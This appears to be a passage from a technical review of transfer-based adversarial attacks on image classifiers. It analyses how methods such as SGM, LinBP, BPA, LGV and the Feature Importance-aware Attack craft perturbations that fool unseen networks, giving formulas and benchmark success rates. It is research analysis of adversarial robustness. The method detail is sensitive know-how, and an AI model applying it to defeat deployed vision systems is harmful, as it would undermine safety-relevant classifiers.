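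Wang, Mo and colleagues also adapted SGM to Inception-v3, which has no skip connections. They multiplied the gradient by $\gamma$ at each convolution, so that the shorter branches of a module count for more. This raised PGD's success rate on VGG-16 from 29.7% to 45.4%, so SGM doesn't need a path that carries features through unchanged. The low-level explanation could still hold in a weaker form if shorter branches preserve more low-level detail than longer ones. In that case, skip connections would help because they are the shortest paths available.

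### Moving away from the data

Another explanation concerns the training data. Networks are reliable on images that resemble their training images and much less reliable elsewhere. If several networks learned from the same data, a perturbation that moves an image away from that data should cause trouble for all of them. Zhu and colleagues, who introduced the Intrinsic Adversarial Attack (IAA) in 2022, proposed a score for how well an attack follows this direction:

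$$\mathrm{AAI}=-\,\mathbb{E}\left\langle\frac{\nabla_x J}{\|\nabla_x J\|_2},\;\nabla_x\log p_D(x\mid y)\right\rangle$$

Here $p_D(x\mid y)$ is the probability density of images in class $y$. The gradient of its logarithm points towards more typical images of the class, so a high score means the attack moves towards less typical ones. Wang, Mo and colleagues omit the minus sign from the formula, but their description of the score requires it.

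Their Proposition 1 connects this score to SGM. It considers a classifier made of a single residual block,

$$\hat y=x+g(x),\qquad x,\hat y\in\mathbb{R}^2$$

and an attack on the hinge loss $\sum_i y_i\max(0,1-\hat y_i)$. It also requires, for all $x$ in the data distribution,

$$\|\nabla_x g\|_F\le 1,\qquad 0\le\frac{\partial^2 g}{\partial x_i^2}\le\frac{\partial^2 g}{\partial x_i\,\partial x_j}$$

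The first condition limits how strongly the residual module responds to its input, and the second limits how it curves. Under these conditions, SGM's gradient scores at least as high as the ordinary gradient for some $\gamma$ between 0 and 1.

The proposition's setting is much simpler than ResNet-50. Its input has two numbers, whereas a 224×224 colour photograph has 150,528. The networks in the experiments have many blocks, and the usual attacks maximise cross-entropy rather than hinge loss. A module built only from convolutions and ReLUs is piecewise linear, so its second derivatives are zero almost everywhere and it meets the second condition trivially. The proposition also doesn't identify the useful $\gamma$, and "at least as high" includes the case of no improvement. Wang, Mo and colleagues present it as one explanation in a specific setting. Their supporting experiments measure success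 rates, which would rise under the other explanations too.

Attacks designed to improve this alignment provide better evidence. IAA replaces each ReLU with softplus, a smooth curve of similar shape, and scales the residual modules. It tunes both changes by Bayesian optimisation, a search that uses earlier trials to choose the next settings. In the 2026 benchmark by Wang, Ge and colleagues, IAA fooled VGG-16 81.7% of the time, compared with 73.2% for SGM. The smoother activation may account for some or all of that difference.

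The Distribution Relevant Attack (DRA) fine-tunes the surrogate's weights so that its gradients more closely match those of the data distribution. It reached 96.8% on VGG-16 and had the highest average of any attack in its category. Aligning gradients with the data distribution therefore seems to be a good aim for an attacker. To show that this alignment explains why SGM works, someone would have to measure the score on full-size networks as $\gamma$ falls and check that transferability changes with it.

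### Spreading the perturbation

Wang, Mo and colleagues also looked at which parts of an image SGM affects. They used SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of an image to map the pixels that influence a network. Maps from two ResNets and two DenseNets highlighted different parts of the same four photographs. This would help explain why ordinary adversarial images transfer poorly, since a perturbation concentrated on the areas one network relies on may miss the areas another relies on.

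They then made SGM images on DenseNet-121, lowering $\gamma$ from 1.0 to 0.5. The highlighted areas became broader, and ResNet-50 became less confident in the correct class. Its confidence fell from 41.4% to below 0.0001% for one image. For another, it rose from 19.7% to 21.9% at $\gamma=0.9$ before falling to 5.5%.

The numbers cover only four images and measure ResNet-50's confidence, not how far the perturbation spread. The fall in confidence shows that the images transferred better, but not that the spreading caused it. Wang, Mo and colleagues describe the change as a shift from local to global features. This is compatible with the low-level explanation, because edges and textures occur all over a photograph.

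### Interactions between regions

Wang, Ren and colleagues offer an explanation based on game theory. They divide the perturbation into a 16×16 grid of regions and measure the interactions between them. For a set of regions $S$, let $v(S)$ be the surrogate's score for the strongest wrong class minus its score for the correct one, when the attacker perturbs only the regions in $S$. The interaction between two regions is the effect on $v$ of perturbing both, minus the sum of their separate effects. If each raises $v$ by 1 alone and the two together raise it by 3, their interaction is 1.

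With more regions, the calculation averages this extra effect over the possible combinations of the others, using the Shapley value, a standard rule for dividing a joint reward among players. Computing every pair separately would take far too long, but the average over all pairs has a much simpler form:

$$\mathbb{E}_{i,j}[I_{ij}]=\frac{1}{n-1}\,\mathbb{E}_i\big[v(\Omega)-v(\Omega\setminus\{i\})-v(\{i\})+v(\emptyset)\big]$$

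Here $\Omega$ is the full set of $n$ regions. It is enough to remove each region once from the full perturbation and to apply each region alone.

The hypothesis is that strong interactions indicate a complex pattern fitted to the surrogate, which is less likely to work on another network. Across ResNets and DenseNets, perturbations with weaker interactions transferred better than others of the same size. The study also found weaker interactions in SGM's perturbations than in the baseline attack's.

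The theoretical argument for SGM is weaker. Wang, Ren and colleagues compare it to dropout, which randomly switches off activations, and rely on an earlier proof that dropout weakens interactions. But SGM does not switch anything off or change the activations.

*Proving Common Mechanisms Shared by Twelve Methods of Boosting Adversarial Transferability* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2022) extends the theory. It gives formal propositions for most of the twelve methods, but its case for SGM still rests on the comparison with dropout. The proofs use a second-order approximation of the loss, assume that the perturbation hardly changes which ReLUs are active, and generally leave out the sign function. Leaving out the sign function suits SGM poorly, because SGM changes a plain sign-gradient attack only where it flips the sign of a gradient component.

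Penalising interactions during the attack tests more directly whether SGM works by weakening them. Wang, Ren and colleagues found that the penalty helped even with VGG-16, a surrogate without skip connections, raising the success rate on ResNet-152 from 45.2% to 64.4%. On the four residual and dense surrogates in the table above, however, the penalty alone averaged 61% to 74%, below SGM in every case. Adding it to SGM raised SGM's averages by 4 to 8 points. If SGM worked only by weakening interactions, penalising them directly should do about as well. The coarse grid may make the penalty less effective, but SGM probably has some other effect as well.

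### Ignoring the gates: LinBP

Guo, Li and Chen (2020) changed a different part of the backward pass in *Backpropagating Linearly Improves Transferability of Adversarial Examples*. A ReLU acts as a gate for gradients: it lets them through where its input was positive and stops them where its input was negative. For a residual block with one ReLU between two weight matrices, the derivative is

$$1+W_iM_iW_{i+1}$$

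where $M_i$ is a diagonal matrix with a 1 for each open gate and a 0 for each closed one. Linear backpropagation (LinBP) runs the forward pass normally, then leaves out $M_i$ in the later part of the network, as if every gate there were open.

The idea comes from Goodfellow and colleagues' early hypothesis that adversarial images transfer because networks behave almost linearly. Guo and colleagues first tested it by removing the ReLUs from the last two blocks of a VGG-19 trained on CIFAR-10. This lowered the network's accuracy, but I-FGSM's success rate against a wide ResNet rose from 64.3% to 76.7%, and to 91.4% with the best amount of fine-tuning. LinBP reached 91.6% without fine-tuning, because it keeps the original forward pass.

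VGG-19 has no skip connections, so favouring them can't explain this result. On a residual surrogate there is a complication. Opening all the gates makes the residual term larger, so a smaller share of the gradient travels along the skip connection. Guo and colleagues took this to be harmful, citing the SGM paper, and rescaled the residual term:

$$1+\alpha_iW_iW_{i+1}$$

The factor $\alpha_i$ restores the term to the overall size it had with the gates in place. LinBP therefore roughly preserves the usual balance between the skip connection and the residual module, and changes only the gradient that comes through the residual module.

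Guo and colleagues compared the methods in 300-step attacks generated on ResNet-50, using the best of nine decay factors for SGM. The results are average success rates, in per cent, on five other ImageNet networks. Perturbation budgets are for pixel values scaled from 0 to 1, so the usual budget of 16 out of 255 is about 0.063.

| Budget | I-FGSM | SGM | LinBP | LinBP with SGM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
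| 0.03 | 22.2 | 32.0 | 46.2 | 52.0 |
| 0.05 | 38.6 | 52.1 | 75.5 | 78.9 |
| 0.10 | 63.1 | 81.4 | 96.9 | 97.6 |

LinBP gained more than twice as much as SGM at the two smaller budgets, even though it doesn't favour skip connections.

### Restoring cut-off gradients: BPA

Like LinBP, the Backward Propagation Attack (BPA) lets gradients through ReLUs whose inputs are negative, but it scales them by an amount that depends on the input. In the backward pass, it replaces the derivative of ReLU with that of SiLU, a smooth function equal to the input times its sigmoid. For an input of −1, the derivative of ReLU is 0, LinBP uses 1, and BPA uses about 0.07. For an input of 1, the three values are 1, 1 and about 0.93.

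BPA makes a similar change to max-pooling, which keeps only the largest value in each small window. Normally the whole gradient returns to the position of that value. BPA instead divides it among all positions with a softmax, which gives larger values larger weights. In a window containing 2, 1, 0 and 0, an ordinary softmax would return about 61% of the gradient to the first position, 22% to the second and 8% to each of the others.

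ResNet-50 has only one max-pooling layer, near the input, but the gradient along every path passes through it. Reweighting the residual blocks, as SGM does, can't restore the gradient that this layer cuts off.

### Random and learned weights

As Zhang and colleagues describe them, Ghost Networks multiply the features on the skip connections by randomly drawn weights in each forward pass. Another version applies dropout throughout the network. The attacker thus gets many slightly different surrogates from one trained model. Unlike SGM, which changes only the gradient, Ghost Networks also change the activations and the loss.

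Gubri and colleagues (2022) compared Ghost Networks with SGM in the supplement to *LGV*, using a ResNet-50 surrogate and a limit on the overall size of the perturbation. For Ghost Networks, they drew the skip weights from 0.78 to 1.22, a range centred on 1, so skip connections weren't favoured on average. Ghost Networks still had a higher average success rate than SGM on all eight victims. The difference was clear on ResNet-152 (60.1% against 49.7%) and negligible on VGG19 (33.6% against 33.3%). Varying the skip weights therefore worked at least as well as consistently favouring skip connections.

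Learning to Learn Transferable Attack (LLTA) is closer to SGM. It replaces SGM's single fixed $\gamma$ with several learned decay factors for the skip connections in the backward pass. It also randomly resizes and pads the image, much as diverse input does. This helps on its own, so any comparison between LLTA and SGM includes its effect.

### Nearby models: LGV

The main method of Gubri and colleagues, LGV (large geometric vicinity), collects a set of related surrogates by training an already trained ResNet-50 for ten more epochs at a high, constant learning rate and saving 40 sets of weights along the way. Each attack step then uses the gradient from one of them. The extra training lowers the surrogates' accuracy from 76.1% to 70.8%, but the adversarial images transfer far better. The success rate on VGG19 rose from 21.1% to 78.0%, compared with 33.3% for SGM on the original network.

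Adding SGM to LGV lowered the success rate on all eight victims by 8 to 20 points, including a fall from 78.0% to 68.5% on VGG19. Adding Ghost Networks lowered it by at most 2 points. Gubri and colleagues argue that transferability depends on the geometry of the loss around the surrogate's weights, and that SGM and Ghost Networks may be poor proxies for it. The drop with SGM is a problem for the idea that gradients from skip connections are always more transferable, since LGV's surrogates have the same skip connections as the original. But the experiment used $\gamma=0.2$, a strong decay that suits ordinarily trained ResNets, and a milder one might have lowered the rates less.

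In the same supplement, adding random noise directly to the gradient brought no improvement at any strength tested, while adding noise to the surrogate's weights raised success rates by 1 to 21 points. To a first approximation, noise in the weights is also noise in the gradient, but it is shaped by the network's structure. Random variation seems to help when it resembles the differences between plausible networks.

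### What the VGG-16 results imply

The benchmark by Wang, Ge and colleagues tests several of these methods on VGG-16, which has no skip connections. All the attacks in this table start from ResNet-50.

| Attack | Change to the surrogate | Success rate on VGG-16 (%) | Gain over MI-FGSM (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MI-FGSM | none | 57.9 | – |
| SGM | reduces gradients from residual modules | 73.2 | 15.3 |
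| IAA | smooths ReLUs and scales residual modules | 81.7 | 23.8 |
| LinBP | ignores ReLU gates | 87.7 | 29.8 |
| LLTA | learns decay factors, also resizes images | 96.6 | 38.7 |
| BPA | restores gradients at ReLUs and max-pooling | 96.9 | 39.0 |

The benchmark lists Ghost Networks at 77.4% and LGV at 97.2% in a separate table of attacks on several models at once. The table's caption lists VGG-16 as one of the surrogates, but 77.4% would be strangely low for an attack on its own surrogate, so Ghost Networks probably used ResNet-50 alone. Comparisons between these two figures and the others are therefore less reliable.

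SGM has the smallest gain of the five attacks in the table, and two of the attacks that beat it don't favour skip connections. On this evidence, favouring skip connections is one of several ways to improve transfer. The ranking is for VGG-16 as the victim and could change with another victim or decay factor. On the four transformers, for example, SGM does slightly better than LinBP on average.

SGM and LinBP may partly fix the same problem. In ResNet-50, each skip connection bypasses two ReLUs in its residual module, so a gradient path through more modules passes through more ReLUs. Which ReLUs let the gradient through depends on the surrogate's weights and can change as the attack alters the image. SGM gives less weight to paths with more ReLUs, while LinBP ignores many of the ReLUs in the backward pass. If so, SGM should help less when combined with LinBP. In experiments by Guo and colleagues,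 SGM raised the success rate of I-FGSM by 13.5 points at a budget of 0.05, but that of LinBP by only 3.4. At 0.03, where success rates were far from their ceiling, it added 9.9 points to I-FGSM and 5.8 to LinBP. The overlap is substantial but incomplete, so ReLUs probably explain only part of SGM's gain.

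## How the Feature Importance-aware Attack chooses and corrupts features

SGM keeps the usual goal of raising the surrogate's loss and changes only how the gradient propagates back to the pixels. The Feature Importance-aware Attack, introduced by Wang, Guo and colleagues (2021) in *Feature Importance-aware Transferable Adversarial Attacks*, replaces that goal with one based on the activations in a middle layer. It weakens the activations that support the correct class and strengthens those that count against it.

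Earlier attacks on middle layers mostly pushed activations as far as possible from their clean values, in any direction. Wang, Guo and colleagues argue that a classifier will use any signal that improves its accuracy, including faint patterns that other networks never learn. An attack that distorts all features equally therefore wastes part of its perturbation budget on patterns the victim model doesn't use. To avoid this, FIA needs to weight each activation by its importance to the decision, while giving little weight to activations that matter only because of some quirk of the surrogate.

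### The aggregate gradient

Let $a_k(x)$ be the feature maps that layer $k$ of the surrogate produces for image $x$. Wang, Guo and colleagues chose conv3_3, the seventh of VGG-16's thirteen convolutional layers. For a 224×224 image, it produces 256 maps of 56×56, or about 800,000 activations.

The gradient of the correct class's logit, $\ell_y$, with respect to each activation is an obvious but noisy measure of importance. A logit is the raw score a network gives a class before converting the scores into probabilities. Slightly increasing an activation raises the correct class's score if the gradient is positive and lowers it if the gradient is negative. On real photographs, large gradient values are scattered over the background as well as the object.

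FIA cleans it up by computing it on many damaged copies of the image. For each copy it draws a random mask $M_n$ that sets each pixel value to zero with probability $p_d$, usually 0.3, and leaves the rest alone. It then adds up the gradients from $N=30$ copies and divides the sum by its own length:

$$\Delta=\frac{1}{C}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\frac{\partial\,\ell_y(x\odot M_n)}{\partial\, a_k(x\odot M_n)}$$

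The symbol $\odot$ means entry-by-entry multiplication, and $C$ is the $\ell_2$ norm of the sum. The result, $\Delta$, is the aggregate gradient, which contains one weight per activation.

Dropping 30% of the pixels is meant to leave shapes and coarse textures recognisable while changing the fine detail. An activation that supports the class because of the object's shape should then get a similar gradient in every copy, while one that depends on fine detail should get gradients that vary in size and sign and largely cancel when summed. If the fluctuations are independent from mask to mask, the stable part of the sum over $N$ masks grows in proportion to $N$ and the fluctuating part only in proportion to $\sqrt N$. Thirty masks then improve the ratio between them by a factor of about 5.5 over a single mask.

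This argument covers only stability on the surrogate. The formula doesn't involve a second network, so the claim that stable gradients are also shared across networks needs experimental support.

A small example has three features, A, B and C, and three masks.

| Feature | Gradient, mask 1 | Gradient, mask 2 | Gradient, mask 3 | Sum | Δ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 1.1 | 1.0 | 3.0 | 0.98 |
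| B | 0.8 | −0.7 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.07 |
| C | −0.2 | −0.3 | −0.1 | −0.6 | −0.20 |

The length of the sum is $\sqrt{3.0^2+0.2^2+0.6^2}\approx3.07$, and dividing by it gives the last column. Feature B ends up with almost no weight. With mask 1 alone, the weights would have been 0.74, 0.66 and −0.16, and B would have looked nearly as important as A. Feature C's gradient is never large, but it always has the same sign, so C ends up with about three times the weight of B.

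Dividing by $C$ does not change the finished image, because MI-FGSM rescales the gradient at every step. FIA does not rescale the gradients from separate copies before adding them, so copies with larger gradients contribute more to the sum.

### Corrupting the features

With the weights fixed, the loss is a weighted sum of the activations of the altered image:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{FIA}}(x^{adv})=\sum_j \Delta_j\, a_{k,j}(x^{adv})$$

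The attack minimises this sum with the momentum steps of MI-FGSM, but subtracts each step instead of adding it. FIA computes $\Delta$ once, from the clean image, and reuses it for all ten steps.

Suppose the activations of A, B and C in the clean image are 2, 3 and 1. Lowering A by 1 reduces the loss by 0.98. Reducing B to 0, a change three times as large, reduces the loss by only about 0.2, as does raising C by 1. An attack that only maximised the total change in the features would reduce B to 0 rather than lower A by 1.

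In the released code, the VGG-16 attack reads conv3_3 after its ReLU, so activations there cannot be negative. The attack can lower a feature with a positive weight only to zero, while it can keep raising one with a negative weight. A feature that is zero in the clean image passes no gradient back through its ReLU, so FIA can activate it only as a side effect of changing other features, even if its weight is strongly negative.

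The loss also doesn't include the scores of the incorrect classes. The usual cross-entropy loss rises when the correct class's score falls or when another class's score rises. FIA works only against the correct class, so a perturbation that lowers every score equally leaves the prediction unchanged. This may be one reason FIA fools its own surrogate a little less reliably than MI-FGSM. The widest gap in the 2021 tests was on Inception-ResNet-v2, a network that combines Inception modules with skip connections, where FIA succeeded 89.2% of the time and MI-FGSM 99.3%.

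### A linear stand-in for the upper layers

It is easier to see what FIA does by leaving out the masks. With a single unmasked copy, $\Delta$ is the ordinary gradient at layer $k$, divided by the positive number $C$. At the first step the altered image is still the clean one, and the chain rule gives

$$\nabla_x\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{FIA}}(x)=\Big(\frac{\partial a_k}{\partial x}\Big)^{\!\top}\!\Delta=\frac{1}{C}\Big(\frac{\partial a_k}{\partial x}\Big)^{\!\top}\frac{\partial \ell_y}{\partial a_k}=\frac{1}{C}\,\nabla_x\ell_y(x)$$

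The sign function removes the factor $1/C$, so FIA's first step is the same one an attacker would take to lower the correct class's logit directly, whichever layer FIA uses.

From the second step on, an ordinary attack recomputes the whole gradient at the new image, where some ReLUs in the upper layers have switched on and others off. FIA recomputes only the part below layer $k$ and reuses $\Delta$ for the rest. This in effect replaces everything above layer $k$ with a fixed linear function of the activations. The masks change only the slope of that function, which becomes the average gradient over thirty masked copies of the image instead of the gradient at the clean image.

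This gives a second reason, besides the choice of important features, why FIA might transfer. Dong and colleagues blamed poor transfer on small regions near the image where only the surrogate makes mistakes. Once the attack's iterations no longer use the upper layers, the peculiarities of those layers can't lead later steps into such regions. LinBP also linearises part of the network, but it treats every ReLU gate there as open, while FIA averages over the gate states in the masked copies. *Yet Another Intermediate-Level Attack* (2020) also uses a linear function of middle-layer features, and estimates the function's weights from the features and losses along the path of a baseline attack.

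FIA reduces to familiar attacks at the extreme choices of $k$. If $k$ is the logit layer, $\Delta$ has a single nonzero entry, for the correct class, regardless of the masks, and FIA is an ordinary iterative attack on that logit. If $k$ is the input image, the loss is a weighted sum of pixel values, so its gradient is constant. Ten steps of 1.6 in the same direction then add up to one step of 16, and FIA becomes single-step FGSM with the logit as its loss and an averaged gradient.

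Attacking a middle layer is a compromise between the iterative attack, which fools the surrogate more reliably, and the single-step attack, which transfers better. FIA follows the curvature of the lower layers but not the upper ones.

### Which layer to attack

Wang, Guo and colleagues ran FIA on a series of layers in Inception-v3 and VGG-16. With both surrogates, its success rate on other networks peaked at middle layers. Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Improving Adversarial Transferability via Neuron Attribution-Based Attacks*, found the same on Inception-v3 with their own related attack, although deep layers were best for fooling Inception-v3 itself. This matches the overfitting that the iterative attacks show.

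Wang, Guo and colleagues explain the peak by arguing that early features have little to do with any class and late ones are specific to the surrogate. *Intermediate Level Adversarial Attack for Enhanced Transferability* (2018) had based an earlier attack on a similar hypothesis, that networks form similar low-level features but diverge from some layer onwards. The best layer to target would then be the last one before they diverge.

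Its longer successor, *Enhancing Adversarial Example Transferability with an Intermediate Level Attack* (2019), adds a geometric explanation. The decision boundary is closer to linear in a deeper layer's feature space, but the attack has less room to move the features there. The best layer is the latest one that still leaves enough room. This fits FIA well, since its loss treats everything above layer $k$ as linear, which is a poor assumption at an early layer because it covers nearly the whole network. Both explanations predict a peak at a middle layer, so the peak doesn't help to choose between them.

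"Middle" is a loose word here. These are the layers that Wang, Guo and colleagues used.

| Surrogate | Layer | Position |
|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | conv3_3 | seventh of thirteen convolutions |
| Inception-v3 | Mixed_5b | first of eleven Inception modules |
| ResNet-152 | last layer of the second group | after 11 of 50 residual blocks |
| Inception-ResNet-v2 | Conv_4a | before the first residual block |

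The layer chosen in each of the two residual surrogates affects which parts of the network FIA can depend on. In ResNet-152, the gradient in each of the ten update steps passes through at most eleven residual blocks, and the other thirty-nine affect the attack only through the fixed importance weights $\Delta$. In Inception-ResNet-v2, every skip connection comes after the chosen layer, so the gradient in the update steps passes only through a short chain of ordinary convolutions and pooling, and the skip connections affect only $\Delta$. SGM, by contrast, acts on the skip connections at every step.

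The preference for middle layers also appears in two attacks that each use their own loss rather than FIA's. *Attention-aggregated Attack for Boosting the Transferability of Facial Adversarial Examples* (2025) reports it for face recognition, and *FSPGD* (2025) reports it for semantic segmentation, in which a network labels every pixel.

DenseNet may be an exception. *Feature Space Targeted Attacks by Statistic Alignment* (2021) found that middle layers worked best for targeted attacks made on VGG-19, Inception-v3 and ResNet-50, but images made on DenseNet-121 transferred better from deeper layers. DenseNet's concatenation could explain this, because a deep layer's output still contains the earlier feature maps from its block unchanged. An attack on a late layer is therefore partly an attack on early features too. For each surrogate, the best layers were much the same across victim models,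 so an attacker can choose the layer by testing on a second network of their own, as with SGM's $\gamma$.

### What the masks contribute

Three losses in the 2021 paper separate the ingredients of the attack. In each case the attacker maximises the loss:

$$\mathcal{L}_1=\sum\big|a_k(x)-a_k(x^{adv})\big|$$

$$\mathcal{L}_2=\sum\Delta_{clean}\odot\big(a_k(x)-a_k(x^{adv})\big)$$

$$\mathcal{L}_3=\sum\Delta\odot\big(a_k(x)-a_k(x^{adv})\big)$$

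$\mathcal{L}_1$ only measures how far the features have moved. $\mathcal{L}_2$ weights these changes by the gradient from the clean image, $\Delta_{clean}$, which is the unmasked case above. $\mathcal{L}_3$ weights them by the aggregate gradient instead. Since $a_k(x)$ is a constant, maximising $\mathcal{L}_3$ is the same as minimising FIA's loss. Attacks using $\mathcal{L}_3$ transferred best, so averaging over masks improves on the plain gradient.

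The comparison does not measure the effect of freezing the upper layers. That would require comparing $\mathcal{L}_2$ with an ordinary iterative attack on the same logit, but the baselines attack the cross-entropy loss. MaskBlock, an attack in the 2026 benchmark by Wang, Ge and colleagues, gives a rough idea of how much masking helps without frozen upper layers. It masks blocks of the image in turn and accumulates the gradients. With ResNet-50 as the source model, its success rate on VGG-16 was 6.4 points above MI-FGSM's, about half of FIA's gain of 13.3. On Inception-v3 it gained 4.5 points, against 2.8 for FIA. Masking by itself appears to produce part of FIA's gain, but the comparison is only suggestive because MaskBlock hides whole blocks while FIA hides scattered pixels.

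The attack's success depends heavily on the type of corruption. The paper's supplementary material reports success rates on Inception-v4, with Inception-v3 as the surrogate, when other transformations replace the random masks.

| Transformation | Success rate on Inception-v4 (%) |
|---|---|
| Random masks | 83.5 |
| Gaussian noise | 65.8 |
| Median filter | 62.5 |
| Gaussian smoothing | 60.2 |
| JPEG compression | 59.8 |

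The three weakest transformations are deterministic, so at a fixed setting all thirty copies would be identical, and adding up their gradients would cancel nothing. Gaussian noise is random but still falls almost 18 points short of masking. The supplement doesn't list the strengths used for these transformations, and a better-chosen noise level might have narrowed the gap.

With Inception-v3 as the surrogate, Wang, Guo and colleagues tried drop probabilities from 0.1 to 0.5 with 5 to 40 masks. At 0.5, the masks destroyed too much of the image's structure, and the success rate fell sharply. The best drop probability was between 0.2 and 0.3 for ordinary victims and about 0.1 for adversarially trained ones. The main experiments use 0.3 and 0.1 respectively, so the attacker has to know which kind of victim to expect.

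More masks helped, with diminishing returns, as expected from the $\sqrt N$ argument. Going from 30 to 40 masks improves the ratio of stable to fluctuating gradient by only about 15%. The final number of masks is 20 in the paper's discussion of parameters, but 30 in its experimental set-up, the supplement and the code's example commands. The code also takes the probability of keeping a pixel, 0.7, whereas the paper gives the probability of dropping it, 0.3.

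### The 2021 experiments

Wang, Guo and colleagues tested FIA on the 1,000 ImageNet-compatible images from a 2017 competition on adversarial attacks. They ran the attack for ten steps and let each pixel value change by at most 16. They used four surrogate models and seven normally trained victim models: Inception-v3, Inception-v4, Inception-ResNet-v2, ResNet-50, ResNet-152, VGG-16 and VGG-19.

The comparison attacks included PIDIM and the Feature Disruptive Attack (FDA), an earlier attack on middle-layer features. PIDIM combines diverse input with a patch-wise method that spreads any change beyond a pixel's budget to neighbouring pixels. The table gives each attack's average success rate, in per cent, on the six networks other than the surrogate.

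| Surrogate | Skip connections? | MI-FGSM | FDA | PIDIM | FIA | FIA with PIDIM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inception-v3 | no | 36.7 | 54.8 | 61.5 | 74.0 | 82.4 |
| Inception-ResNet-v2 | yes | 46.6 | 52.8 | 65.1 | 73.7 | 80.3 |
| ResNet-152 | yes | 64.6 | 66.0 | 85.6 | 87.3 | 91.9 |
| VGG-16 | no | 84.4 | 78.8 | 91.1 | 96.0 | 97.2 |

FIA outperforms MI-FGSM by a large margin in every case. For example, attacks transferred from Inception-v3 to ResNet-50 succeeded 70.4% of the time with FIA, 48.4% with FDA and 33.1% with MI-FGSM. From VGG-16 to Inception-v3, the success rate was 95.7% with FIA and 80.3% with MI-FGSM.

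FIA's lead over PIDIM depends much more on the surrogate, averaging 13 points with Inception-v3 but less than 2 with ResNet-152. Adding PIDIM to FIA raised the average success rate with every surrogate, so their gains don't fully overlap.

FIA needs thirty gradients to compute $\Delta$ before its first step, then ten more for its updates. A graphics processor can compute the thirty in parallel, but for a fair comparison Wang, Guo and colleagues also gave the other attacks 40 steps, with Inception-v3 as the surrogate. FIA still had the highest average success rate at 74%, followed by PIDIM at 62%. The researchers say the other attacks tend to get worse with more steps because they overfit. FDA's average did fall from 55% to 39%, but the average for diverse input rose from 49% to 61%.

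FIA beat FDA for every pair of networks in the 2021 tests, but not when Zhang, Wu and colleagues reran both attacks on 1,000 images from ImageNet's validation set with a later version of ResNet-152. With Inception-v3 as the surrogate, FIA was again far ahead, fooling the ResNet 71.6% of the time against 35.4% for FDA. With the ResNet as the surrogate, FDA did slightly better than FIA on Inception-v3 (83.9% against 83.0%) and Inception-v4 (84.1% against 81.6%). Weighting features by an aggregate gradient evidently helps a lot with some surrogates and little or not at all with others.

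### Adversarially trained victims

Another five victim models had been trained on adversarial images. Two were versions of Inception-v3 and Inception-ResNet-v2 with ordinary adversarial training. The other three had ensemble adversarial training, like the defended victims in the SGM experiments. FIA is compared here with PITIDIM, which adds translation invariance to PIDIM. "FIA with PITIM" combines FIA with the patch-wise method and translation invariance. The success rates below are averages over the five victims, in per cent.

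| Surrogate | MI-FGSM | PITIDIM | FIA | FIA with PITIM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inception-v3 | 15.9 | 39.5 | 43.8 | 58.9 |
| Inception-ResNet-v2 | 22.4 | 53.8 | 48.1 | 52.0 |
| ResNet-152 | 33.5 | 54.4 | 60.0 | 63.8 |
| VGG-16 | 59.8 | 51.0 | 83.3 | 73.1 |

FIA alone beats PITIDIM with three of the four surrogates, even though it has no technique designed for defended networks. It does best against the two victims with ordinary adversarial training. Against the Inception-ResNet-v2 hardened by ensemble training, PITIDIM does better with every surrogate except VGG-16.

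With VGG-16 as the surrogate, adding translation invariance and the patch-wise method made FIA worse by an average of 10 points. PITIDIM also did worse than MI-FGSM with this surrogate. Smoothing the gradient seems to help when a surrogate's gradient transfers badly to defended networks, and to hurt when it already transfers well.

Generating the images on ResNet-50, ResNet-152, VGG-16 and VGG-19 together raised FIA's average to 86.6%, only 3 points above its average with VGG-16 alone. Diverse input, the best competing attack in that test, averaged 78.4%.

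The supplement also tests three defences that did well in the 2017 competition, using adversarial images generated on Inception-v3. FIA was weak against them by itself but useful when added to other methods. Against HGD, a defence that cleans the input image, FIA alone had a success rate of 15.4%, compared with 31.3% for PITIDIM. A combination of several input and momentum techniques reached 51.0% without FIA and 68.1% with it.

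FIA's advantage on adversarially trained networks nearly disappeared in the 2026 benchmark, which included one such network. With ResNet-50 as the source model, FIA succeeded against it 41.1% of the time and MI-FGSM 40.6%.

### The surrogate without skip connections

VGG-16 was the best surrogate in both tables, even though it has no skip connections. FIA doesn't need them because it only requires a layer whose activations it can weight. On the three Inception-type victims, which appear in every comparison between VGG-16 and ResNet-152, FIA's average success rate was 94.5% with VGG-16 as the surrogate and 81.4% with ResNet-152.

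VGG-16 also had this advantage with MI-FGSM, where the two surrogates were even further apart on the same victims, at 78.7% and 50.4%. Images made on VGG-16 transfer well whether or not the attack weights features, and FIA narrows the gap for other surrogates.

Wang, Guo and colleagues suggest that smaller and less complicated networks give better adversarial images, because a larger network has a larger search space and more local optima to get stuck in. VGG-16 is simpler and shallower than ResNet-152, but it has about 138 million weights, more than twice as many. The lack of skip connections can't be the whole explanation either, because Inception-v3 also lacks them and was one of the two worst surrogates. The four surrogates differ in depth, width and layout, so the experiments can't show which property of VGG-16 matters.

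All twelve target models in the 2021 tests were convolutional networks, so those results are not evidence about transformers. In the 2026 benchmark, FIA did 2 points worse than MI-FGSM against ViT when ResNet-50 was the source model.

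## Feature-level attacks before and after FIA

FIA is one of several attacks that target activations inside the surrogate instead of its final output. Each attack must specify which activations to change and in which direction. FIA does this by lowering a weighted sum of activations, $\sum_j w_j a_j$, which pushes activations with positive weights down and those with negative weights up, giving priority to those with larger weights in absolute value. Many of the other methods can be written the same way with different weights, which makes them easier to compare.

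The case for attacking features comes from *FDA* (2019), the paper on the Feature Disruptive Attack. It used feature inversion, which reconstructs an image from a layer's activations, to examine an ordinary attack on VGG-16's output. The attack changed the label but left most of the evidence for the original label in the deep features. The image reconstructed from those features still looked remarkably like the one reconstructed from the clean photograph.

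The paper also proposed two measures of damage, the original label's rank after the attack and the new label's rank before it. An attack that only swaps the top two labels counts as a full success on the surrogate, but another network that uses the same features slightly differently may well still return the correct label.

### Maximising distance: TAP and NRDM

The Neural Representation Distortion Method (NRDM, 2018) has the simplest loss in the family. It chooses one layer and moves its activations as far as possible from their clean values:

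$$\max_{x^{adv}}\ \big\|a_k(x^{adv})-a_k(x)\big\|_2$$

NRDM doesn't need the image's label, but it must start from a random perturbation because the gradient of the squared distance is zero at the clean image. The gradient with respect to activation $j$ is $2\,(a_{k,j}(x^{adv})-a_{k,j}(x))$, so each activation is weighted in proportion to how far it has already moved. NRDM therefore keeps pushing activations in the direction they first moved, whether or not they matter to the model's decision.

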